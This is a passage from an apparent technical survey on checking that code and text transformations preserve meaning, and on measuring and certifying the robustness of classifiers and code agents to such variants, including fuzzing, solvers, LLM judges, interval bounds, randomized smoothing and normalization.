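One tool moved the declaration of `i` into the header of the first loop, `for (int i = 0; ...`, so `i` no longer exists when the second loop needs it. Another tool renamed variables but overlooked the assembly code that some Devign functions contain.

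A single bad result was enough for rejection, so the figure of 23 doesn't mean most of the variants were wrong. Some of the transformations may also have worked on the data their designers had in mind. But an evaluator who downloads a transformation and applies it to new code is in the same position as Hort and colleagues.

The 16 transformations that passed may still contain errors. If a transformation goes wrong on 10% of functions, 20 randomly chosen results will all be correct about 12% of the time. Even if the reader notices every error, 20 correct results rule out only error rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might expose further faults, and call for a shared framework of transformations with proofs of correctness.

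The 16 transformations changed the predictions of two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. About half of the changes were from "vulnerable" to "non-vulnerable", and the rest were the reverse. Most of the edits were trivial. On average, 6.3 of the transformations applied to a function, including the four that changed only whitespace, comments or dead code.

These detectors were weak, with accuracies of 65% and 62% on a dataset where always answering "non-vulnerable" would score about 54%, so their instability is weak evidence of how a better detector would behave. Taking a majority vote over each function and its variants lowered VulBERTa's accuracy to about 51%.

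### From parsing to fuzzing

Automatic checks range from very cheap ones that catch only gross errors to expensive ones that cover every input. This Python function shows what the cheaper ones miss:

```python
def combine(a, b):
    return a + b
```

Swapping the operands of `a + b` gives `b + a`. This makes no difference for numbers, but with strings, `combine("ab", "c")` returns "abc" before the swap and "cab" after it.

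Parsing confirms only that the code is syntactically valid. It takes a fraction of a second and works on a function without the rest of its project, which is why studies of code snippets rely on it. The swapped version of `combine` passes, and so does the C code whose second loop uses a missing variable. Duan and colleagues could not run most of their snippets, so they used parsing and other static checks on those and did not claim that the variants were equivalent.

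Compiling also catches undeclared variables and many type errors, so it would normally catch the loop error. It doesn't catch `n <= i`, which is valid C, and it requires the headers and libraries that the code depends on. *NatGVD* (2025), a study of attacks on vulnerability detectors, compiled every variant and found no failures. Two of its authors then compared 100 randomly chosen variants with their originals by hand and judged them all equivalent. If the two readers missed nothing, the overall error rate is probably below 3%. The evidence about any one type of transformation is much weaker, because the 100 files had to cover all of them.

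Running the project's existing tests catches any change that makes a test fail, but this requires code that runs and good tests. For example, if every test of `combine` uses numbers, the swapped version passes them all.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often existing tests miss changes in a program's behaviour. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs without changing what the programs did, and analysed 3,538 results. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original on at least one input. About 22% of these faulty rewrites passed every existing test. Having more tests didn't help much, since the dataset with 21 tests per problem missed about as many faults as the one with three.

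An evaluator who used those tests as a filter would have kept 202 faulty rewrites. If all 2,605 apparently equivalent rewrites also passed, about 7% of the final set would have been faulty.

Differential execution runs the original and the variant on the same inputs and compares the results. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct output in advance, so any valid input can be used. The check rules out differences only on the inputs tried, and only in what the evaluator records.

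Fuzzing generates the inputs automatically, usually thousands of them. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, have a language model write a generator that produces valid inputs, then vary those inputs to reach as many parts of both programs as possible. By default, their tool stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. It would probably catch the error in `combine`, but only if the generator produces strings as well as numbers.

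Fuzzing can miss rare differences. If two programs differ on one in 10,000 of the inputs that a fuzzer generates, 1,000 independent inputs will miss the difference about 90% of the time. Tests that reach every branch of the code can also miss differences. Calling `put` once with `i` = 3 and `n` = 5, and once with the values reversed, covers both outcomes of the bounds check, but the vulnerable and patched versions behave identically on both calls. Dristi and Dwyer note that agreement on the generated inputs is not a formal proof of equivalence.

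A stricter applicability condition can instead prevent the error. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a tool that tries to infer the types of both operands in Python code and swaps them only if the order doesn't matter for those types. The tool would not swap the operands in `combine`, because the types of `a` and `b` can't be inferred from the function. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) similarly reports discarding every operand swap in Java where a function call might have had side effects.

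### Solvers and proofs

A solver can check all inputs at once. The evaluator translates both programs into logical formulas and uses the solver to determine whether any input makes their results differ. For the two versions of `put`, the solver would return the case where `i` equals `n`. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent, provided the translation is accurate.

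Loops are the main difficulty because they can run any number of times. Many tools examine only a fixed number of iterations, so they miss differences that appear later. Alive2, which checks a widely used compiler's optimizations, has this limit. Solvers can also run out of time, and since no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, some of these failures are unavoidable.

A machine-checked proof can cover every input and any number of iterations. Someone writes the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. This has traditionally taken a lot of expert work. It also leaves a gap between the formal model of a program and the program that actually runs. In *ProofWright* (2025), a language-model agent writes a formal model of a graphics-processor program in the language of the proof assistant Rocq and proves that this model meets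 the specification, but the proof doesn't show that the model matches the program.

Robustness studies are rarely this thorough. *Fool Me If You Can* used eight kinds of transformation to make 9,565 variants of 620 compiled programs. Changing compiled code is delicate because instructions that look interchangeable can have different side effects. For example, `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` both set a storage slot in the processor to zero, but the second also changes status flags that a later instruction may read.

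The researchers adapted one group of transformations from an older tool for 32-bit Windows programs and tested each one on sample code. They state that they only "partially validate" these transformations, which "are not formally verified". Even without proofs, producing the 597 variants in this group took 624 hours of computing, and 23 programs exceeded the two-hour limit.

The caveat matters for BinShot, a model that decides whether two pieces of compiled code do the same job. It recognized 95% of matching pairs before these transformations and 27% afterward. Invalid variants could explain that whole drop only if at least 68% of the rewritten pairs no longer matched, which seems very unlikely. A drop of a few points would be much harder to interpret.

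### Language models as judges and provers

Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent is much easier than building a solver, but in early 2025 the results were poor. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 78.0% right. Renamed variables were the easiest case, where the best score was 91.5%. In the two hardest categories, where guessing would give 50%, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%.

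For programs that run on graphics processors, o3-mini also erred mostly by rejecting equivalent pairs. It recognized 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. If an evaluator used it to filter a pool of such variants, half of them valid, it would discard most of the valid variants, and about a quarter of those it kept would be invalid. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to extensive restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look different. A filter with this bias would therefore tend to remove the heavily restructured variants, which are the ones that make a test demanding.

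Dristi and Dwyer compared three language models with their fuzzer. When the difference was a single small edit, the models detected at least 95% of non-equivalent programs. When the two programs were separately written solutions to the same problem, the models detected 82%, 75% and 51%, compared with 92% for the fuzzer. These percentages count only differences that the benchmarks' own tests reveal. The fuzzer also supplies an input on which the programs differ, which anyone can run to confirm the result. Only 11% of the inputs that the weakest model generated for the separately written programs made them behave differently.

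Recent models can do better by writing proofs. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages invented for the purpose. A model had to divide the two programs into matching fragments and state how the programs' variables were related before and after each pair of fragments ran. A checker then tested whether these claims were true and whether they fitted together. A model could leave a claim it couldn't prove as an explicit assumption for a solver to check.

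When the models gave only a verdict, they were right 90.6% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The checker accepted only 56.4% of the models' first proofs, but about 80% after the models received feedback on their errors. GPT-6.1 Sol had 94% of its proofs accepted at the first attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5% with feedback.

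A model can give a correct verdict based on a false argument. In one example, two programs each draw a row of a fractal and reset the variables `x` and `y` for each pixel, one at the end of a pixel and the other at the start of the next. Opus correctly answered that the programs were equivalent, but claimed that `x` and `y` always matched at the top of the main loop. In a sample run, `x` and `y` were 0 and 0 at that point in one program and 5 and 0 in the other. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it eventually found a relation that did hold there.

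The models also misjudged some individual steps. They agreed with the solver on 98.8% of claims, but most of the claims were true. Of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, the models accepted 27 (6.6%).

An accepted proof can also leave most of the verification to the solver, which checks loops only up to a limit. In first attempts that passed, assumptions covered 16% of the program statements for GPT-6.1 Sol and 94% for GPT-6 Luna. The benchmark had no non-equivalent pairs, so it doesn't show how often a model would accept a faulty rewrite. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) describes a benchmark better suited to measuring this, which pairs correct rewrites with very similar ones that change the program's behaviour.

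### Human checks of rewritten text

Checks that run programs or prove things about them don't work for text, so evaluators ask people, or a language model such as the judge Tran used for perturber, whether the meaning is preserved. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human raters in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They studied general-purpose language models, not classifiers, but the checking procedure would be the same for a sentiment classifier.

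One program rewrote prompts to imitate the English of people with one of eight first languages, for example by leaving out articles or changing word order. Another added typing errors at three rates. Two members of the research team compared each rewritten prompt with its original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt counted as keeping its core content only if it kept both its overall meaning and the information needed to do the task.

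| Rewritten prompts | Core content kept |
|---|---|
| Second-language style, eight settings | 60.0% to 73.3% |
| Typing errors, low rate | 88.3% |
| Typing errors, moderate rate | 76.7% |
| Typing errors, severe rate | 63.3% |

A separate check of prompts with both kinds of change found that the share keeping their core content fell from 91.7% to 79.2% and then 70.8% as typing errors increased. Some of the rates for a single kind of change were lower, but this check used a different sample of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that the errors cancel out.

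### Correcting a reported drop in accuracy

Rates like these put a limit on how much of a drop in accuracy an evaluator can attribute to poor robustness. Let $D$ be the reported drop and $v$ the share of variants that are valid, meaning that they keep their correct answer. The drop is a weighted average of the drop on valid variants, $D_v$, and the drop on invalid ones, $D_u$:

$$D = v\,D_v + (1-v)\,D_u.$$

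The drop on invalid variants can't exceed 100%, so $D_u \le 1$ and

$$D_v \ \ge\ \frac{D-(1-v)}{v}.$$

For example, Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell 39.7 points, from 76.9% on the original problems to 37.2% after Arabic-style rewriting and severe typing errors. If 70.8% of the rewritten problems were valid, accuracy on those fell by at least (39.7 − 29.2) / 0.708, or about 15 points, so the invalid problems can't explain the whole drop. The drop on the valid problems could also be larger than the reported one. If the model did as well on the invalid problems as it had on their originals, the drop on the valid ones was 39.7 / 0.708, or about 56 points.

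After the correction, a smaller drop may no longer be evidence of a weakness. Severe typing errors alone lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same problems by 5.8 points, from 96.8% to 91.0%. With a validity rate of 63.3%, invalid problems could account for up to 36.7 points, which is more than the whole drop. The bound therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 has any weakness to typing errors.

Both examples use validity rates that Liu and colleagues measured across six benchmarks, and the second shows why this is risky. GPT-5.2 gave the original answer to 91.0% of the mathematics problems with severe typing errors. If only 63.3% of those problems kept their core content, the model must have given the original answer to at least 27.7% of the problems even though they had lost core content by the raters' standard. Either mathematics problems keep their core content more often than other prompts do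 when typing errors are added, or a prompt can lose core content by that standard and still contain enough information to recover the answer.

For a classifier, it would be better to have people label the variants without seeing the originals. The evaluation depends on the label, and a film review full of typing errors may still be obviously negative even if readers can no longer tell what happens in the film.

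The sample of rated variants also needs to be large. The rate of 70.8% comes from 68 of 96 prompts, and ordinary sampling error could put the true rate as low as about 62%. At that rate, the guaranteed drop for Llama 3 8B shrinks from 15 points to about 2. The uncertainty is even greater because the 96 prompts were all versions of 12 originals.

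## Guarantees over a declared set

Once an evaluator has fixed a declared set, the question of whether a classifier labels every variant in it correctly has a definite answer. If the set is small, the evaluator can run the classifier on every variant. If the set is too large for that, the evaluator may still be able to prove the result by calculating a bound on the classifier's score across the set, or by making the classifier convert every variant to the same standard form before labeling it.

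### Trying every variant

Zhang and colleagues call the worst-case accuracy $A_S$ "exhaustive accuracy" when they measure it by running the classifier on every variant. Accuracy under an attack is always at least as high as $A_S$ and can be higher.

The two figures can be far apart when developers train a classifier against the same attack they test it with. Zhang and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers in several ways, then tested them on sentences with up to two typos, one adding a character and one replacing a character, both from neighbouring keys.

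| Training method | Accuracy on original sentences | Accuracy under the HotFlip attack | Exhaustive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| On random variants | 74.5% | 57.0% | 33.8% |
| On variants found by HotFlip | 76.1% | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| Search combined with bounds | 71.6% | 65.0% | 55.2% |

Training on HotFlip's variants gave the highest accuracy under HotFlip, but when every variant was checked, that classifier was no more accurate than the one trained on random variants. It had learned to handle the variants that HotFlip finds, and HotFlip now missed failures on 37% of the sentences.

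Trying every variant soon becomes impractical, and for code there is probably no general shortcut. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of edits for a $k$-adversary is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which most researchers believe is easier. Particular programs and lists of edits can still be easy to check.

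### Bounding all the variants at once

A simple sentiment classifier shows how to check a set without listing it. The classifier adds up a weight for each word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose a review contains the words "good" and "fun". The declared set lets "good" become "decent" or "fine", and "fun" become "amusing", which makes six variants including the original. The weights are:

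| Part of the review | Permitted words and their weights |
|---|---|
| "good" | good 1.2, decent 0.5, fine 0.3 |
| "fun" | fun 0.9, amusing 0.6 |
| All other words together | −0.4 |

The lowest possible score comes from taking the lowest weight in each row, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5. This is above zero, so all six variants get the label "positive". In general, if $b$ is the total weight of the fixed words and $S(w_i)$ contains the word $w_i$ and its permitted substitutes, the lowest score is

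$$b + \sum_i \min_{w \in S(w_i)} \mathrm{weight}(w).$$

The calculation saves almost no work here, but for the twenty-word review with 3.7 quadrillion variants it would require looking up only 120 weights. Such a proof is called a certificate. The technique is called abstraction because it replaces a set of variants with a simpler description that includes all of them.

Now suppose someone points out that "solid" is also a synonym for "good", and that the classifier has learned a weight of −0.3 for it. The worst score becomes −0.3 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the classifier labels a solid and amusing film bad. The certificate was valid, because it covered only six variants and the classifier labels all six correctly, but the claim that the classifier was robust to synonyms was false from the start.

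The bound is exact for this classifier because each word adds the same amount regardless of the other words. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, so the usual method, interval bound propagation, works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with the lowest and highest values each input number can take over the permitted words. From these it calculates a range for every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the final score.

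These ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose a network stores the weight of the first word in two places and later subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. But the method only records that each copy lies between 0.3 and 1.2, so it gives a range of −0.9 to 0.9 for the difference. Errors like this can build up until the range for the final score includes both labels, even if no variant changes the answer. A failed certificate is therefore not evidence of a failure, and the share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound:

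$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ A_S(f) \ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Training can keep the ranges useful even when the calculation is long. Jia and colleagues built a toy task in which a network reads up to ten words and determines whether the first and last are the same. A variant could replace all the words in between with any others in the vocabulary. After training that penalized wide ranges, a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates its memory after each, had a certificate for all 1,000 test examples.

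### Splitting a specification between search and bounds

A limit on the number of edits makes abstraction harder. Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the original and each string one edit away, multiply it by the number of edits allowed, and find ranges that contain the results. They prove that these ranges always include the whole declared set, but the ranges can also include much outside it.

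For example, suppose a variant of the string "cc" can have one letter moved back a place in the alphabet, another moved forward a place, or both. Counting "cc" itself, this allows seven strings, including "bd" and "db". The ranges let each letter be anything from "a" to "e", which makes 25 strings. A classifier that handles all seven correctly still gets no certificate if it fails on any of the other 18.

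The method also requires every variant to have the same length as the original, so it can't handle deletions or insertions. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues therefore split each specification in two, using search for deletions, insertions, repeated words and swapped letters, and abstraction for synonyms and neighbouring-key typos. For each training text, their method searches for the most damaging results of the first group of edits. It then calculates a bound on the classifier's loss when edits from the second group are added to each result, and trains the classifier to reduce the largest bound.

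The last row of the typo table comes from this method, which more than doubled the exhaustive accuracy of ordinary training. It also helped a classifier that reads whole words. With up to two function words deleted, two words repeated and two replaced by synonyms, exhaustive accuracy was 42.4% after ordinary training, 51.0% after training on HotFlip's variants and 59.8% after the combined method. Accuracy on the original sentences fell from 82.4% to 77.7%.

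Using abstraction alone reduced accuracy much more on one set that allowed it, which consisted of one letter swap and one neighbouring-key typo. Accuracy on the original sentences fell to 58.8%, compared with 77.0% after ordinary training, because the classifier had to handle many inputs that were not variants of any sentence.

The combined method does not produce certificates, because its search can miss the worst result and the bound it passes to training may therefore be too low. Zhang and colleagues had to enumerate the variants afterwards to measure each classifier's robustness. The method also did not work for recurrent networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* describes a follow-up method, ARC, that can certify these networks, but according to Bouri and colleagues it becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions grows.

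### Bounds on how fast the score can change

Bouri and colleagues bound the score by limiting how fast it can change. Let $F(x)$ be the score and $\delta_j$ the amount by which a substitution changes the $j$-th input number. Let $M_j$ be the steepest slope that $F$ can have in that direction, and $T_{jk}$ a limit on how quickly the slopes themselves change. Then

$$|F(x') - F(x)| \ \le\ \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

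If the right-hand side is smaller than the distance from $F(x)$ to the point where the label changes, the substitution can't change the label. The second sum is new, since *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) had limited only the slopes. But it doesn't improve the certificate, because $M_j$ limits the slope everywhere. The first sum is therefore already a valid bound, and adding anything to it makes the bound looser. Training a classifier to keep $T_{jk}$ small may still make it more stable.

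The results are also weaker than they look. Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a classifier that sorts Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics. This figure is accuracy under an attack, so it doesn't measure how many questions have a certificate. It isn't even an upper bound on exhaustive accuracy, because the attack takes its substitutes from a different source than the declared set does.

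The test also used only questions that the classifier answered correctly before the attack. Its accuracy without the attack was 63.3%, so it withstood the attack on about 57% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 49% for the 2025 method, so the improvement is about 8 points, not the reported 23.4.

### Certificates from majority votes

Randomized smoothing is another way to get a certificate, and it treats the classifier as a black box. It generates many random versions of an input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. For instance, *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks some words in a text and fills the gaps with similar ones. Any resulting guarantee applies to this procedure and not to the original classifier.

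The guarantee is easiest to see when each random version hides most of the input. Suppose a function has ten identifiers (the names of its variables and functions) and each random version hides nine of them. If an attacker renames two identifiers, 80% of the random versions hide both, so those versions are unchanged and get the same answer. The attacker can change at most 20% of the votes. If more than 70% of the votes were right before the attack, more than half are still right after it. In general, if $p$ is the share of right votes before the attack and $\beta$ is the share of random versions that reveal a renamed identifier, the majority vote stays right whenever $p - \beta > 0.5$.

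In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to code and describe their certificates as the first for neural models of code. They report that an attacker can rename an average of 1.63 of the 6.55 identifiers in a function without changing a vulnerability detector's answer. For clone detection, the averages are 2.39 out of 8.20. They estimate the share of correct votes from a sample, so each certificate is supposed to hold with 99.9% confidence.

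One of the proof's two gaps is that it assumes the random versions hide identifiers, but the method only adds, replaces or deletes some of their characters. Changing `env` to `enQv` leaves most of the name visible, so random versions of the original and of the attacker's program can still differ in ways that affect the vote.

The proof also requires $p - \beta p > 0.5$. This condition is weaker than $p - \beta > 0.5$, and it guarantees the answer only if the right votes are spread evenly over the random versions. In the example with ten identifiers, suppose 65% of the votes are right. The weaker condition gives 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.52, so the method would issue a certificate. But if the classifier relies on the two renamed identifiers, the attacker may turn 20% of the votes from right to wrong. Only 45% would then be right, and the answer would change.

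Whatever the status of the certificates, the voting reduced the average success rate of three attacks on the vulnerability detector from 42.4% to 9.7% in tests, while the detector's accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Even a sound certificate may cover too little to stop a real attacker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes an earlier malware detector with a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes. Attackers can often change more bytes, and several published attacks do so and evade detection. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) tries to cover the more realistic changes made by metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code.

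### Converting every variant to a standard form

*Robustness Against Relational Adversary* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) introduces normalize-and-predict, an approach that avoids having to bound the classifier. In both training and prediction, a program called a normalizer converts each input to a standard version, its normal form, and the classifier receives only that.

The vulnerable function `put` and its rewritten variant show how this works. Suppose the declared transformations are renaming parameters, swapping the sides of a comparison, and switching between bracket and pointer notation. A normalizer could name the parameters `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` in order, write every comparison with `<` or `<=`, and always use brackets. Both versions then become

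```c
void put(char *a, size_t b, size_t c, char d) {
    if (b < c) return;
    a[c] = d;
}
```

The patched function has `b <= c` in the second line, so the classifier can still tell it from the vulnerable one.

Write $N(x)$ for the normal form of $x$. If an attacker can turn $x$ into $z$ with declared transformations and could also reverse them, an exact normalizer gives both the same normal form. So

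$$N(z) = N(x) \ \Rightarrow\ f(N(z)) = f(N(x)).$$

The guarantee holds for any number of steps between $x$ and $z$ and for any kind of classifier. It ensures only that the classifier's answer stays the same. If the classifier is right about the original, it is therefore right about every variant, so its worst-case accuracy over these transformations equals its ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee does not cover undeclared transformations. For example, a programmer could rewrite the body of `put` as `if (i <= n) buf[i] = c;`, which has the same flaw. The normalizer in the example would turn this into `if (c <= b) a[c] = d;`, a different normal form, and the classifier might classify it as safe.

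### Normalization in practice

Finding an exact normal form can take too long, because the number of variants may grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues use a faster method that repeatedly applies any transformation that removes a particular feature, such as a `for` loop or a C-style print command. Each step reduces the total number of these features, so the process must end, but two variants of the same program can still end up in different forms.

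They tested the method on authorship attribution, using 1,632 programs by 204 contestants in a programming competition. The attack could use 42 transformations, and the normalizer covered 35 of them. Those left out included renaming variables to imitate another author. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, the 2022 version of the work, report these accuracies for a recurrent network:

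| Transformations used in the attack | Ordinary training | Training on attacked programs | With normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| The 35 declared | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| All 42 | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

With an exact normalizer, the first two figures in the last column would be equal. They differ by 7.5 points because the faster method sometimes gives variants different normal forms. The theorem therefore doesn't fully apply to this system, and 71.2% is again only an upper bound on its exhaustive accuracy.

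The seven undeclared transformations lowered accuracy by another 21 points. For a random forest classifier, they lowered it by 33 points, from 70.5% to 37.3%. Normalization still helped against the larger attack because it left the attacker with fewer useful edits.

Training on attacked programs did much worse. It took more than 20 days, even with the attack weakened to save time, while normalization added less than 12 hours. The resulting network was about 60% accurate against the weakened attack but only 30.8% accurate against the full one.

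### Where normalization costs accuracy

Normalization removes information, some of which may help predict the label. On unaltered programs, it lowered the recurrent network's accuracy by about 10 points and the random forest's by about 14.

Merging inputs lowers accuracy only if their likely labels differ. Wang and colleagues show that robustness requires this loss of accuracy when an attacker can turn each input into the other. For example, if two system functions do the same job but malware authors prefer one because it is more convenient, that function is a useful warning sign. A classifier that relies on it will miss any malware whose author switches to the other function.

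Normalization can lower worst-case accuracy when transformations work in only one direction. Suppose an attacker can turn program $x$ into either $z_1$ or $z_2$ by adding code, but can't reverse either change. Suppose also that $x$ makes up 2% of inputs, while $z_1$ and $z_2$ make up 49% each and have different labels. If all three share a normal form, the classifier must give them the same label and will be wrong about half the time. Without normalization, it can label $z_1$ and $z_2$ correctly and be wrong only on $x$, for a worst-case accuracy of 98%. Wang and colleagues therefore give programs the same normal form only if an attacker can turn each into the other, and prove that this never lowers the best achievable worst-case accuracy.

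They used both kinds of transformation in a test of malware detection. The detector's only input was which of 22,761 system functions a program calls. An attacker could replace a call with an equivalent one, which is reversible, or add unnecessary calls, which was not reversible in this test. The researchers normalized the replacements using nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions and trained the detector on attacked examples to handle the additions.

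| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| Training on attacked examples only | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Normalization and training on attacked examples | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The combined method wrongly flagged 11.9% of harmless programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended detector. Its guarantee covers only the replacements. The evidence for robustness to added calls is that three attacks rarely succeeded, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

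## Results when the set of transformations is widened

Evaluators have to test rewrites outside the declared set to find out whether a classifier's robustness extends to them. Xu and colleagues expanded their set from 11 operators to all 51 in their catalogue. Other researchers have gone beyond the usual lists by collecting programmers' edits from real projects or by asking language models to invent new ones.

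### Edits mined from real projects

Zhu and colleagues tested agents rather than classifiers. Each agent had to search a whole code base for a vulnerability and write an input that triggers it, which is much harder than returning a label. The researchers had noticed that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a program and miss the same flaw in the next, even though both versions worked the same way. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, a programmer had moved some code into a helper function, which separated two function calls that the agent needed to connect. The agent followed false leads until its budget ran out.

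To find more edits like this, they searched a public collection of about 700,000 commits (recorded changes to a code base) and kept 2,047 that changed at least ten lines of C or C++. A language model described up to three edits in each commit in general terms, such as moving duplicated cleanup code into a helper. They then grouped similar descriptions, merged overlapping groups and removed superficial edits such as renaming. This left 48 categories, of which 25 change the structure of the code, 15 make it more robust and 8 make it faster. They tested the 21 most frequent categories, which cover 84% of the commits.

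Many of these edits are missing from standard catalogues. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude restructuring across functions, but programmers do it whenever they move shared code into a helper. Other mined edits replace a fixed-size buffer with a container, turn nested branches into early returns, or parallelize a loop. A language model applied each edit to the target code base, so the same category of edit could produce quite different code in different places.

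The test used known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. An agent could read the source code but not run it, received no description of the flaw, and had a budget of $2 per attempt. The test covered seven models in nine combinations with the software that operates them. Average success was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% under six standard synthetic rewrites and 19.1% under the mined rewrites. Success was lower under the mined rewrites than under the synthetic ones in all nine combinations, by an average of 7.8 percentage points.

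These averages make the standard list look weaker than it is, because they include edits that have little effect, such as removing comments. Renaming identifiers cut the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, run with OpenAI's Codex software, from 63.3% to 30.0%. Only two of the 21 mined edits cut it more, and this agent's average success rate across the mined edits was 36.8%. An evaluator who reported only the most damaging edit would therefore have found most of this agent's weakness with the standard list.

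The two lists differed more when the agent could try to undo the edits. Before searching for the flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol could spend up to $8 rewriting the code to make the flaw easier to find. When the researchers told it which transformation they had used, it regained 25.9 points on the synthetic rewrites but only 3.5 on the mined ones, where it remained 30.1 points below its score on the original code. An agent can replace meaningless variable names with sensible ones, but a helper function added by a rewrite looks like any other helper function. A normalizer would probably have the same difficulty. These recovery figures are for one agent only.

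A larger search budget didn't close the gap either. On six of the mined edits, chosen because they were especially damaging, the agent's success rate stopped rising at about 42%, even with four times the usual budget. Combining edits lowered the success rate. Three mined edits gave an average of 34.4% when applied singly, 26.7% in pairs and 20.0% all together.

The amount of code an edit changed was a poor predictor of how much it reduced average success. Replacing raw pointers with objects that free their own memory changed a median of 368 lines and reduced success by about 64%, more than any other edit. A renaming edit that keeps the old name as an alias changed a median of 7,215 lines but reduced success by about 47%.

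### Whether the mined edits preserved behaviour

Zhu and colleagues ran each project's tests and replayed the input known to trigger the flaw. They also fuzzed the original program for 48 hours, ran the resulting inputs on the rewritten version and compared the outputs. They acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee equivalence.

They also checked 63 rewrites from three projects by hand and found 58 equivalent to the original. The other five changed how the program handles null pointers. In the compression library c-blosc2, for example, passing a null pointer as the name of a compression method crashed the original program, but the rewritten version falls back on a default method. The researchers accepted these rewrites because their test inputs are never empty files. If memory violations count as behaviour, the c-blosc2 rewrite is not semantics-preserving, because it fixes a flaw.

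Errors at this rate can't explain the results, because even if 8% of all rewrites were invalid and the agents failed on every one, that would account for less than 3 of the 13.7 points lost. But three projects are a small sample, and the vulnerability test covers only one input. An edit that adds safety checks could block most of the inputs that used to trigger the flaw while the known input still triggers it. The agent's task would then be harder for a reason unrelated to how it reads code. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since edits to structure lowered success by about as much (14.1 points) as edits for robustness (13.8 points).

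The main test also favoured the original code, because it used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on that code. An agent whose success varies from version to version will tend to do worse on any version other than the one used to select the task. The researchers therefore repeated the test on eight randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, and the rates of two weaker agents fell by more than half. This suggests the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers list only 17 or 18 rewritten code bases for each edit.

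It is also unclear how much of this applies to classifiers. A classifier that reads one function can't get lost in a large code base the way an agent can. Many of the mined edits affect several functions or files, so an evaluator couldn't apply them to a single function without changing the task.

### Transformations invented by a language model

The evidence for classifiers comes from Auto-SPT, which Hooda and colleagues used to test clone detectors. The system prompts a language model to propose a transformation that would work on five example programs and differs from all those already proposed. For each transformation, the model then writes 20 candidate programs to carry it out. The system runs every candidate on 1,000 programs and keeps the one with the highest average score. A rewritten program scores 0 if it fails its unit tests. Otherwise, its score is the detector's rating of the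 original and rewritten programs, from 0 for a clone to 1 for a non-clone. A candidate therefore scores well only if it often preserves a program's behaviour while misleading the detector.

The new types misled three other detectors much as they had misled CodeBERT, whose average rating they raised to 0.95:

| Detector | Four common types, existing implementation | Same four types, five implementations of each | Twenty new types |
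|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

Snowflake's model looked like the most robust of the four detectors under the common transformations, but under the new ones it outperformed only CodeBERT. Testing with only the common transformations therefore produced the wrong ranking as well as scores that were too favourable.

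Hooda and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether a longer list is really a wider one. Let $D_k^T(x)$ be the largest distance, by the detector's rating, between any two programs that $k$ steps from the list $T$ can produce from $x$. The diversity of the list is

$$\Delta_k^T(x) = \frac{D_k^T(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\, D_k^{T \setminus t}(x)},$$

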